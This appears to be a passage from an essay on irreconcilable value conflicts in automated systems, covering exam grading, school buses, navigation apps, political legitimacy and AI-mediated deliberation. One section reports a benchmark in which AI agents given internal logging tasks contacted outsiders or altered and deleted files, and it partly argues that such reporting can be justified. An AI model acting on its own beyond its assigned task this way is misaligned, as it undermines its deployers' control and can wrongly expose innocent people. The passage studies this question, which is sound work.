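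Critics had raised this objection before the results came out. In correspondence that Schools Week published in 2021, one had warned that students would be judged on their schools' record rather than individual merit, and that improving schools would suffer. Ofqual had considered giving credit for improvement but decided against it because few schools improve steadily. In 2015 and 2016, only 0.8% had results that rose faster than the national average in both years. This was a sensible reason not to predict improvement from past trends, but the decision left students at a school that had improved with no way to prove it.

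The results came out on 13 August. Students protested, and four days later the government and Ofqual gave way and let students receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020), so at least 37.7% of entries got an A or A*. According to Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, average grades rose most at schools and colleges with weaker past results, probably because they had the most room to rise.

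The retreat moved the losses to students whose teachers had graded more strictly than others, and to people from other years who would compete with the 2020 students for jobs and courses. University places were scarce, and each school had an incentive to grade generously even though grades would mean less if every school did the same.

More consultation of the same kind would probably not have prevented the protests. In Ofqual's public consultation, 89% of respondents supported its aims and 54% agreed with giving the statistics more weight than the teachers' grades, but they answered before anyone knew whose grades would fall. A better design might have let students appeal quickly with their own evidence, such as marked coursework. Exams held safely would have removed most of the conflict, because they would have shown whether the student ranked fourth deserved an A. Without exams, Ofqual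 had to decide how many students it would grade too low in order to keep the others' grades credible. People could reasonably disagree about that number, and whatever it was, the students graded too low would have a valid complaint.

### School start times in Boston

In Boston, buses were the scarce resource. A bus can serve two schools in one morning only if the second starts later, so a district that wants fewer buses has to stagger its schools' start times.

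A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won a Boston school district competition for better bus routes. The team included Dimitris Bertsimas, who also worked on the liver simulations. Its algorithm assigned students to stops, joined the stops into routes and assigned buses to the routes. According to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, the algorithm reduced the fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017.

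The team then used the algorithm to help choose start times, with three main objectives: to let teenagers start later, because early starts deprive them of sleep; to send younger children home earlier in the afternoon; and to save money on buses. By the team's figures, the plan the district announced in December 2017 would have cut the share of high-school students starting before 8 a.m. from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. from 33% to 15%. But most schools would have had to change their times, and some elementary schools would have started as early as 7:15 a.m.

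Parents had arranged jobs and childcare around the existing timetable, and many protested. The city withdrew the plan about two weeks after announcing it, although the researchers continued to work on the buses. K-12 Dive, an education news site, later quoted Bertsimas as saying, "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture." This may explain some of the anger, but a mother who would have had to leave a six-year-old at school by 7.15 and collect him in the early afternoon could understand the benefit to teenagers and still be unable to keep her job.

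Both sides could agree that teenagers need sleep. Their conflict came mainly from scarcity. More money would have removed much of it by paying for after-school childcare and for enough buses to start high schools later without pushing elementary schools so early. The district could also have limited how far any school's start time moved, or introduced the changes over several years, though either would have reduced the savings the researchers found.

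Two difficulties would have remained. A school has one start time, which cannot suit both parents who start work at seven and parents who start at ten. Keeping the old timetable was also not a neutral choice, because it left teenagers tired. They had less reason to protest because nobody had taken anything away from them.

### Shortcuts through Leonia

Navigation apps have set drivers against the residents of the streets they use. Leonia is a small borough in New Jersey, about a mile from the George Washington Bridge to New York. Its police chief blamed apps such as Waze for directing thousands of cars a day through the borough, and said he had only 18 officers to deal with them, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018). Residents also had reason to fear for their safety. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Jersey town closes streets to reduce traffic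 congestion due to apps* reports that a school bus struck and fatally injured a woman in Leonia in 2014, on a day when trouble at the bridge had affected the area.

In January 2018 Leonia banned non-residents without business in the borough from most of its streets at rush hour. Offenders risked a $200 fine or up to 15 days in jail. The ban divided the borough. WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018) reported that local businesses complained they were losing customers. The ban also angered commuters. Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer who drove home to Edgewater through Leonia every day, sued the borough, and the state's transport department joined the case. Rosa told News 12 New Jersey that without the side streets she had to sit in the traffic for New York.

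Rosa and the department won. The ban was void because it affected a state road and the borough had not obtained the department's approval (Bariso, 2018, *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*). Leonia passed new versions, but the department rejected them in 2020, and an appeal court upheld that decision (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2022, *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17*). The department had argued that closing the streets would create new hazards. It had also counted the traffic and concluded that drivers leaving the highway to reach the bridge through local streets did not cause Leonia's traffic patterns. The borough was still relying on a study from 1998. After four years, the two sides still disagreed about the facts as well as about whose interests should come first.

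The evidence from Los Angeles is stronger. Cabannes (2022) found in *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* that the number of cars leaving one highway at a particular exit roughly tripled between 2014 and 2017. Between 2014 and 2015, trips on nearby local routes became about 20% slower, while the highway trip took about as long as before. Cabannes thinks navigation apps were the likely cause, but did not have the records of individual journeys that would prove it.

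An invented example shows how an app can burden residents without helping drivers. Suppose 100 drivers commute each morning and can take either a highway, which always takes 30 minutes, or a route through a village, which takes 10 minutes plus 0.2 minutes for every driver who uses it.

| Drivers using the village | Minutes through the village | Average trip for all 100 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 30 |
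| 25 | 15 | 26.25 |
| 50 | 20 | 25 |
| 75 | 25 | 26.25 |
| 100 | 30 | 30 |

If an app always recommends the faster route, it will keep sending cars through the village until both routes take 30 minutes. All 100 drivers are then in the village, and they are no better off than if the village had closed its streets. Reducing the number from 100 to 50 would help both drivers and residents. Below 50, each additional car kept out of the village makes the average trip longer, so the interests of drivers and residents conflict.

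More elaborate studies reach different conclusions about whether apps save time overall. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) models two routes with limited capacity. In that model, when many drivers use an app and follow its advice closely, the average trip can become longer, and some cars can get stuck in a queue before reaching either route. *Traffic flow splitting from crowdsourced digital route choice support* (2020) presents a model in which sharing traffic information never shortens the average trip. But Cabannes describes one small network in which everybody gains as more drivers use apps and another in which everybody loses, so the effect depends on the road network. In Google's own simulation, its service cut travel time in Salt Lake City by 6.5% on average.

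In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome with up to 100% of drivers following a navigation app. In Milan, universal use of Google's or TomTom's services cut carbon dioxide emissions by 19–22%. In Rome, most services reduced emissions when some drivers used them, but four of the six increased them by up to 9% when everyone did. Traffic also moved towards main roads, whose share of emissions in Florence rose from about 18% to 36%. This suggests that apps do not generally push traffic into residential streets, although streets that serve as useful shortcuts may still get more.

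The conflict comes partly from incentives. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study in which routes chosen for the common good cut the time lost in congestion by up to 30%. But in the village example, 50 drivers would have to accept a trip ten minutes longer than that of the other 50. An app that advised this might lose users to a rival. A toll on the village route could achieve the same result, and a rota could share the faster trips fairly.

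Even if tolls and rotas stop drivers from making one another's trips longer, they cannot settle how much traffic Leonia should accept. Residents may think that a street where children play should not take the highway's overflow traffic. Commuters may reply that they help to pay for public roads and that Leonia's residents drive through other people's towns. A tunnel under the borough would satisfy both sides, but neither would want to pay for it.

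### Self-driving cars and their buyers

In these three cases, the people who objected were mostly those who stood to lose. But the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon and his colleagues Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found that the same person can take both sides. In 2016 they published six online surveys of people in the United States about self-driving cars that could not avoid killing someone. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Respondents were still much less willing to buy such a car than to see other people use one, and they preferred to ride in a car that protected its passengers.

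This is a social dilemma because if everyone bought a car that protected its passengers, more people might die than if nobody did. Governments often solve such problems by making the same rule for everyone, but respondents disliked that too. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required it to minimise deaths. The researchers pointed out that if self-driving cars were safer than human drivers, a rule that put buyers off could cause more deaths than it prevented.

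Later research supports the first half of this finding more clearly than the second. The Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million decisions from people around the world, also found a strong preference for saving more lives, but it did not cover which car people would buy. Answers about an imaginary purchase may also be a poor predictor of real ones, since buyers also consider price and comfort, and few dealers mention that a car might sacrifice its passengers.

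Better brakes and lower speeds would make these emergencies rarer. Real cars seldom face a choice between certain deaths. They mostly distribute small risks, for example through how much room they leave a cyclist. Consultation might persuade some buyers to accept a common rule, since they are pedestrians too. But people could still reasonably disagree about whether a car should give its passengers special protection, as a doctor has special duties to her own patients, or whether everyone on the road should count equally.

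### AI agents that discover wrongdoing

AI agents can face a similar conflict between the organisation that uses them and the public. In *ToolAlignBench*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) asked 12 language models to summarise and log a company's internal documents in 128 invented scenarios from 16 fields, including finance, healthcare and aviation. In half of the scenarios, the documents revealed serious wrongdoing, such as the distribution of expired medicines. The other half looked similar but contained no wrongdoing. The agents could write to the log, send emails, and export, change or delete files. Each model went through every scenario five times.

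The researchers also tested modified versions of four models from which other developers had removed much of the safety training. The percentage of runs in which an agent contacted outsiders, such as regulators or journalists, about documents that revealed wrongdoing was:

| Model | With safety training | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.4 | 6.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 27.5 | 0.3 |
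| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| Qwen Coder 32B | 7.2 | 5.0 |

Safety training seems to have made Gemma and Mistral more likely to report their employer. Llama showed no such effect. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini contacted outsiders in only 0.3% of all runs. Keluskar and colleagues attribute the low rate to training the model to put its deployer's instructions above other demands.

These results do not show agents consistently taking the public's side. The researchers count a run as misaligned if the agent contacts outsiders or if it exports, alters or deletes files, and deleting evidence of fraud does not help the public. Judging by its figures, Gemma also contacted outsiders in about 9% of the runs where the documents revealed no wrongdoing. A company wrongly reported to a regulator, and any employee named in the report, would have a fair complaint.

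Whether the agents disobeyed is also debatable. Their instructions described them as tools for internal logging and auditing, but let them decide when and how to use the tools available and did not forbid them to contact outsiders. Some documents did forbid disclosure, but a company that hides dangerous medicines has no valid claim to an agent's silence. Where the wrongdoing is certain and serious, only one side has a claim worth protecting, so the conflict is not irreconcilable.

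Much of the difficulty comes from incomplete rules and uncertain facts. Nobody had told the agents what to do if they found evidence of a crime, and they could not interview anyone or inspect a warehouse. A company could give its agents a protected way to alert its ethics committee and require a person to respond. This would resolve many cases without agents leaking confidential papers because of a misunderstanding.

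It would not help if the committee were part of the fraud. An agent that always obeys would then help conceal the fraud, while an agent willing to report outside the organisation will sometimes expose innocent people. Keluskar and colleagues do not say which is better. They mainly ask that agents be predictable, so that organisations know what they are deploying. But predictable obedience would suit a dishonest company, and its customers would have no reason to accept it as a fair balance.

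### How far these cases can support a general claim

These examples are not a fair sample of automated systems, because systems that everyone accepts rarely make the news. The exam grades, the Boston timetable and Leonia's streets became well known because people protested.

A larger collection of failures has the same bias. *Traffic jam by GPS* (Schade, Savino and colleagues, 2024) screened 3,052 news articles and analysed 90 that described harm from navigation apps, such as traffic jams and lorries stuck in narrow lanes. Seventy-nine of the 90 came from Britain or the United States. The collection is a useful guide to the kinds of harm that apps can cause and to how towns respond, but it cannot show how often apps cause harm, because the researchers looked only for articles that reported it. A newspaper report also cannot usually establish that an app was to blame. In Leonia, the press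 and the police chief blamed the apps, but the state's traffic counts suggested another cause.

Some conflicts also get little publicity. Tired teenagers in Boston attracted less attention than parents facing a new timetable, and a student who got too low a grade from a strict teacher in 2020 may never have found out. Counting protests could therefore overestimate or underestimate the number of serious conflicts.

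The survey and the benchmark used questions that contained a conflict by design, so their results show how people or models respond to conflicts, not how often conflicts arise. Gemma's rate of 43.4% therefore does not predict its rate in an ordinary office, where few documents reveal a crime. The models were also small, and several were already old when the study appeared.

One clear counterexample would refute the claim that good design can always find a balance. None of the three public failures quite provides one, because exams, buses or tolls would have removed much of each conflict. But they do count against the weaker claim that a competent team with good data and respectable aims will find a balance with the time and money it actually has. Ofqual and the Boston researchers were both such teams, and both had their results withdrawn.

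To learn how common such conflicts are, researchers would have to start with a complete list of the automated systems in some field, such as all the software that school districts use to set their timetables. They could then ask who lost out in each district, including districts where nobody complained, and whether any affordable alternative would have met those people's claims.

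## What could make a decision legitimate to those whose values lose?

A student whose grade fell in August 2020 could object that the grade was wrong, that nobody would accept a system that produced it, or that Ofqual had no right to decide it. Answering one of these objections does not answer the others, because an accurate grade can still cause a protest and a regulator with the right to make a decision can still make it badly.

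The third objection concerns legitimacy, which is the right to make decisions that bind people, including those who disagree. Legitimacy matters most in irreconcilable conflicts, because then nobody can show the losing side that the decision was right.

### Right, accepted or authorised

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance or with fairness, accuracy and efficiency. Acceptance is a poor guide because the public can be wrong, as it was about Volkswagen and Enron before their misconduct came to light. The public may be especially likely to misjudge automated systems, because people stop questioning what they use every day, data seem objective, and companies often keep their software secret. If patients stop complaining about a triage screen, that shows they tolerate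 it, but not that the hospital was entitled to impose it. Acceptance still matters in practice, because a system that patients refuse to use will fail, and the fear of losing public support can make organisations behave better.

Fairness and accuracy do not confer a right to decide. Suppose you are good with money and care about a friend who is not. You would manage the friend's savings better, but that does not entitle you to take them over. Stone and Mittelstadt draw on the philosopher Seth Lazar's distinction between what power is used for, how it is used, and who holds it. Power can be used for good ends and in the right way by someone who has no right to hold it. An unauthorised act can still be justified. If the triage software crashed and a visiting doctor began sorting the patients, she might be right to do so even though she had no authority over them.

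### Where a right to decide could come from

John Rawls expected disagreements about religion and morality to last, because honest and intelligent people weigh complicated evidence differently and have had different lives. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he held that political power is legitimate when its holders follow a constitution whose essentials all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse, though perhaps for different reasons. A Catholic may support freedom of conscience because forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because there is no God to obey. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. Unlike a truce, it would survive if one side became strong enough to win.

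Rawls thought that citizens owe one another public reasons on fundamental questions, meaning reasons that people can accept whatever their religion or philosophy. A patient of "religion X" could not use scripture to justify banning examinations for everyone, but could cite religious freedom to refuse one. When public reasons support different answers, he thought citizens should vote for the one they sincerely find most reasonable, and the losers should treat the result as binding even if they think it mistaken.

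The main difficulty is that public reasons leave much undecided. Stone and Mittelstadt note that Rawls meant them for constitutional fundamentals, whereas automated systems raise detailed questions about acceptable risks and errors. When a 25-year-old and an 80-year-old need the same doctor equally urgently, one side can appeal to years of life and the other to equal treatment. Requiring public reasons rules out seeing white patients first, but both of these appeals meet the requirement, so it does not determine which patient should wait.

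Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate over someone who would act better on the reasons they already have by following its instructions than by relying on their own judgement. For example, patients in a waiting room who want the sickest treated first will do better to accept the order the nurse sets than to work one out among themselves, because they cannot see one another's blood pressure. Raz's view also supports accepting the nurse's choice between two orders when neither is better, provided that everyone has reason to want some order rather than none.

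The friend with the savings seems to be a counterexample, but Raz made an exception for matters that people should decide for themselves even if they decide badly. His account has more trouble with disagreement about the reasons themselves. A patient who believes that age should never count will deny that a rule favouring the young helps her act on her reasons. The hospital could not find out whether the rule has authority over her without first settling whether age should count, which is what they disagree about.

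Jeremy Waldron and Thomas Christiano argue that democratic procedure can make a decision legitimate to those who lose. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Waldron argues that people need common decisions even though they disagree about justice. He thinks majority voting respects them because it gives each person's view as much weight as possible while giving everyone else's the same weight. People disagree about rights too, so Waldron would generally leave those disputes to elected legislatures rather than judges. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Christiano argues that everyone's judgement is biased towards their own interests and experience, so people can see that society treats them as equals only if they have an equal say. The same requirement of equality means that a majority loses its authority if it takes away other people's votes or basic liberties.

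Christiano and Waldron would both let a hospital apply a rule that many patients think wrong, if the rule came from a body that answered equally to all citizens. But equal votes may be little comfort to people who always lose. If the same 60% of a town vote together on ten questions, the other 40% lose all ten. Christiano accepts that a permanent minority weakens democracy's claim to authority. A defender of Waldron could reply that someone would have to decide which minorities deserve protection, and would then have more say than everyone else.

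The political theorist Chantal Mouffe distrusts the search for consensus because, she argues, every settlement reflects the current balance of power and excludes somebody, and calling it reasonable hides the exclusion. In her view, known as agonism, democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. A decision can still be made when values cannot be reconciled, so long as the losers can keep opposing it and may one day reverse it. A hospital that followed this view might publish its rule on age together with the case against it, and set a date for reconsidering both.

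However, Mouffe's adversaries must share commitments to liberty and equality, which brings her closer to Rawls than her criticism of him suggests. Agonism also gives little help to people whose loss is permanent. A patient who dies in the queue cannot contest the rule at the next review, whereas the student could appeal against her grade.

### Who authorised the software?

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied Rawls's starting point to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argues that even if somebody discovered the true moral theory, evidence and argument would not persuade everyone of it, so building it into powerful systems would impose it on those who disagreed. He therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles and considers three options.

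One possible basis for legitimacy is an overlapping consensus, perhaps on human rights, which several traditions support for different reasons. The rights with the widest support mostly forbid harm, so they offer little guidance about whom to treat first. Agreement about AI ethics may be shallower still. Gabriel cites an analysis of 84 sets of ethical guidelines, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed widely on what those principles meant. Companies wrote the largest share of the documents, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little part in them.

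Another possibility is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own social position or moral beliefs. Gabriel suggests that they would want AI to be safe and might give priority to the worst off. In the emergency department, though, the worst-off patient could be the 25-year-old, who has lived the fewest years, or the 80-year-old, who probably has the fewest left. People behind the veil cannot favour themselves, but they would still have to decide which of these matters more.

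Gabriel's third approach combines people's views, for instance by voting. He thinks that a vote, unlike a good argument, can show that people have actually endorsed the principles, which helps to make them binding. He acknowledges that the paradoxes of social choice may then return.

Gabriel later developed the idea of a fair process in more detail in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), written with Geoff Keeling. They hold that AI systems should follow principles that come out of fair processes for dealing with the claims of the people affected. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, they think the usual targets, such as following human intentions or being helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance. Their account allows for different principles in a hospital and a school. It also doesn't require agreement, since the 80-year-old could lose her place and still have been treated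 fairly. But she may dispute how strong the other patient's claim was, or whether the process was fair, and the hospital would then need a way to settle that dispute too.

Common ways of training AI may not meet this standard. MINT Research's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises a paper by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, which concludes that crowdsourcing moral judgements, training on human feedback and giving a model a written constitution all fail to make its answers politically legitimate where people reasonably disagree. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) identifies one cause. Preference data record that one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, but not why. A triage system trained on such data could tell the 80-year-old that most people would have put her second, but not their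 reasons, which she might have been able to accept or answer.

Stone and Mittelstadt ask where the software's makers got their power. They think an organisation can automate a decision without fresh approval if it already has the authority it is using. But automation often gives power to someone new. Their example is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It gave its maker, Northpointe, influence over detention that had previously belonged to the state. Similarly, the public may have authorised a hospital to rank patients without authorising a supplier to decide how much reported pain should count.

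Consent could authorise the supplier in some cases, but only if it is informed and people have a reasonable alternative. The DAISY pilot took only willing patients, who could otherwise see a nurse in the usual way. If the machine became the only way into the department, a patient could refuse it only by giving up treatment. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that poor and marginalised people usually have the fewest alternatives, so a system that relies on consent is most likely to be illegitimate towards them.

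They are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which aims to give everyone equal influence over who holds power and what limits apply to it. Voters need not understand the software. Legislators and regulators decide what insurers may do without setting each customer's premium, and they could regulate automated systems the same way. Parliament might decide whether triage software may consider age, and leave engineers to decide how it should measure breathing.

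Many choices are harder to sort. The weight given to reported pain, for example, looks technical but determines whether stoical patients wait longer than expressive ones. Another problem is that wealthy and well-organised people have more influence over legislation. Stone and Mittelstadt respond that legitimacy comes in degrees, so an imperfect democratic process can still confer some. LaCroix (2026) adds in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that one-time authorisation is not enough, and that affected communities need continuing ways to challenge a system's objectives and the standards by which others judge it.

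### Can software help people to agree?

Thorough public deliberation can take many years. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how the United States took 20 years to revise its rules for allocating kidneys. Experts, patients and advocates argued over fairness to older people and other groups, and produced a ten-variable formula that doctors and patient groups widely praised.

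Some of these researchers had already built a system to help people find common ground faster. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people deliberating in ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five. For each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, the procedure had four steps:

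1. Each member privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. A simulated election chose the best.
3. The members ranked the leading statements and wrote criticisms of the winner.
4. The system used the criticisms to write new statements, and the members ranked those.

In one experiment, each of 75 groups had an extra member who acted as a mediator and wrote statements for the group. The mediator earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result does not show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator.

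The researchers also asked people, before and after, whether they agreed with a position such as "taxes are too high". They scored each group by subtracting the percentage on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger, so a three-to-two split scored 20 and unanimity scored 100. The average score rose by about eight points. In one sample, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions did not move closer together, so exposure to other views probably does not explain the change.

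Participants in that sample nevertheless reported no change of view after 60% of the discussions and a move towards the group after 30%. Yet after two-thirds of the discussions they chose the final group statement over their original text as the best expression of what they now thought. The machine therefore produced some real agreement, but more often it produced wording that people could accept without changing their minds. Tessler and colleagues suggest that some people may have endorsed a statement as a fair record of "settled disagreement".

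They also measured how much weight minority opinions had in the machine's statements. Minority opinions made up 29% of the total on average, and their weight was 29% in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms. People's own opinions still moved more often towards the majority, which grew in about 30% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20–26%.

The results were similar in an online assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, but opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no expert evidence. Its conclusions were also not binding, and people might bargain harder over a rule that could delay their own treatment.

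A statement can also win support by avoiding the question. Everyone at the hospital could endorse "triage should be fair to patients of all ages" and still disagree about who goes first. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, therefore scores a statement's quality separately from its popularity. Tessler and colleagues warned in 2026 that large groups might produce especially bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and combining the results in stages. But a view held by one person at every table could disappear at the first stage, even though 100 people held it.

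The simulated election has a similar weakness. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) objects that the voting rule lets even a slight majority override everyone else. In a group of five, three people could secure their favourite statement however much the other two disliked it. The paper proposes guarantees that would let minorities block the statements they disagree with most.

Later experiments suggest that the benefits depend on the task. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups discussed how to divide money between charities. An AI facilitator made no significant difference to how much they agreed, but participants preferred having one. A hospital that relied on satisfaction surveys could therefore conclude that a facilitator had helped people agree when it had not.

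In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to identify the correct candidate. With each of two kinds of AI facilitation, 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) succeeded, compared with 32.6% of groups without it. This is a large improvement, but the task had a right answer. Facilitation might help the members of a hospital panel share what they know about how quickly older patients deteriorate, but that would not mean they could agree on how much age should matter.

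Other critics object to the aim as well as the results. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine gives human participants a secondary role. They write to the machine and never speak to one another. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) concludes from several such critiques that endorsement is not enough and people must also be able to trace, contest and change how a system represents them. Being able to do so would help the patient whose objection became half a sentence in a group statement.

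One safeguard is to leave the last step to people. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a process in which AI helped Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders draft joint statements, but every participant then voted on them, with a simple count and no AI. Another safeguard is to report disagreement. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) recommends that when medical AI agents contradict one another, clinicians should see the conflict instead of a summary that hides it.

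### Deciding without agreement

Suppose the hospital's patients have deliberated and still disagree about whether age should decide between two equally urgent patients. They could still agree on a procedure for deciding.

People could vote in advance on the rule for who is treated first. This is much better than voting on individual patients, which would favor popular people over lonely ones. But voters still know their own ages, so a town full of young families might put the young first out of self-interest. An outvoted 80-year-old can campaign to change the rule, though she may need treatment before the next vote. Under Christiano's limits on majorities, a vote might settle the order of two equally urgent patients, but it could not legitimately exclude everyone over 80 from treatment.

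A lottery would give both patients a chance of being treated first. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk on randomness in automated decisions, draws on John Broome's view that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If one patient's claim were three times as strong as the other's, a weighted lottery could give them chances of 75% and 25%. But the hospital would then sometimes treat the less urgent patient first, and the other could die as a result. Lotteries therefore suit equal or nearly equal claims better than a choice between a patient with a heart attack and one with a broken wrist.

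Even an equal lottery takes sides in the dispute about age. Tossing a coin between the patients gives age no weight, which is what one side wanted all along. The hospital could instead toss a coin between the two rules, and toss it again between the patients if the second rule wins:

| Procedure | Chance that the 25-year-old goes first | Chance that the 80-year-old goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patient first | 100% | 0% |
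| Age never counts, so toss a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Toss a coin to choose between these rules | 75% | 25% |

The last procedure treats the two moral views equally. People on both sides could still reject it, because it gives the 80-year-old a worse chance than one side thinks she deserves and a better chance than the other side does. Nobody should accept treating the views equally if one of them is that white patients should go first.

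Taking turns works well for people who will meet again. The hospital board could choose the Fast questionnaire this year, Welsh next year and Survey the year after. Each member would get their favourite once, although switching costs money and a language may not survive two years out of three without support. But patients in an emergency may never come back for their turn. Defenders of putting the young first sometimes reply that everyone takes a turn at being young. This is a good argument for people who will live their whole lives under the rule, but today's 80-year-old would be given lower priority without having benefited from the rule when young.

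Each community could also choose for itself, as the three hamlets could with the question about violence at home. This is harder with a rule on age, because everyone in a queue has to follow the same rule. If neighbouring hospitals adopted different rules, a patient's place in the queue could depend on which hospital the ambulance went to, and somebody with chest pain cannot compare hospitals to find one that shares their values.

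Compensation is meant to repair the loss without changing the decision, so it can meet part of the moral remainder. The hospital could provide an interpreter for a Welsh speaker who can no longer get the questionnaire in Welsh, or pay for a taxi home for someone who waited past the last bus. This works when the person can replace what they lost. Money cannot bring back a patient who has died or make a disclosed secret private again. If payments are cheap, the hospital may find it easier to keep paying than to stop causing the harm.

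Compensation also cannot give someone the right to make a decision. If you took control of a friend's savings without permission, handing over the profits would not make it legitimate. Similarly, a supplier that quietly chose how much patients' pain should count would not gain the right to make that choice by paying everyone who waited too long.

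## When may a system change its own behaviour without asking again?

Suppose Parliament set limits on what triage software may consider, the hospital consulted its patients, and its board approved the triage weights in January. By June the software has changed the weights, as a self-adaptive system is meant to do. The January decision may have been legitimate even towards patients who opposed it, but it may not cover the June weights, which nobody proposed, debated or voted on.

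People can approve a result or a way of reaching results. If you ask a decorator to paint your kitchen white, you have approved a result, but if you ask for whatever colour suits the room, you have approved the decorator's judgement and have less reason to object to yellow. A board that approves self-adaptive software could mean either, and may never have made clear which.

How much this matters depends on the change. Suppose the software made these three between January and June:

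- **The monitor correction.** One blood-pressure monitor gave readings ten points higher, on average, than nurses' repeat measurements. The software now subtracts ten points.
- **The shift towards speed.** Patients can answer questions at an open desk, where others may overhear, or in a private booth, which is slower. Most patients have started choosing the desk, so the software gives speed more weight and privacy less.
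- **The interpreter rule.** Assessments with an interpreter take longer, so the software now puts patients who need one behind others whose cases are equally urgent.

Suppose 10 of every 100 patients need an interpreter, and everyone used to wait 60 minutes. Under the new rule, those 10 wait 90 minutes and the other 90 wait 54. The average wait has fallen to 57.6 minutes, so by that measure the software has improved the service.

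### The case for changing first

Boltz and colleagues hope that people and systems will be able to react to changes "without requiring explicit awareness, formal approvals, or concerns about the consequences". There are good reasons to want this. For example, after a coach crash, forty casualties might arrive within half an hour, before any committee could meet to revise the order of treatment.

People's values also change, and designers cannot predict how. Autili and colleagues add that even a clearly stated requirement can have several reasonable interpretations, which they call ethical uncertainty. One patient may take "respect patients' privacy" to mean not letting others overhear, while another may take it to mean not keeping records. More research before launch would not remove this ambiguity, because the patients do want different things.

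Sometimes a person's own instruction authorises the change. If a patient withdraws consent to monitoring, the system should respond at once. Making the patient wait for a committee's approval would defeat the purpose of asking for consent.

Delaying a correction can also do harm. If later diagnoses show that the software has been underestimating the urgency of women's chest pain, more women will wait too long during every week the hospital spends seeking approval for a fix. Keeping the old rule is also a choice, as it was when Boston kept the school start times that left teenagers tired.

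Defenders of adaptation can also point out that a nurse who sees a man turn grey moves him up the queue without consulting the board, so it may seem unfair to demand more of software. But the nurse is in the room, patients can argue with her, and her habits affect only one department. A change in software can affect every patient at every hospital that uses it before anyone notices. However, software can record each adjustment and the data behind it, which a busy nurse rarely does, and this makes its changes easier to review afterwards, provided that somebody does so.

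### The case for asking again

When the board chose the weights, its members could explain their reasons and patients could answer them. The software gave speed more weight because a percentage had risen, which leaves a patient who thinks privacy matters more with nobody to persuade.

People who lose from a change may not know about it. A woman who waits 90 minutes for an interpreter will probably assume that the hospital is busy. She cannot appeal against a rule she has never heard of, or suggest that the hospital use telephone interpreters.

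This is a problem for Boltz and colleagues' proposal, because they also want a fallback that limits or blocks the system when its goals conflict with people's ethics. The two ideas are compatible in principle, since routine changes could go unnoticed while serious conflicts triggered the fallback, but something has to detect those conflicts. Boltz and colleagues assign part of this task to the Connector, the software that represents each person, which checks whether its model of that person is still accurate. They also want the system to tell people about its changes and take their possible reluctance into account. This is a better safeguard than hoping the system can change without people being aware of it, but the two aims are hard to combine, because people cannot object to a change they don't know about.

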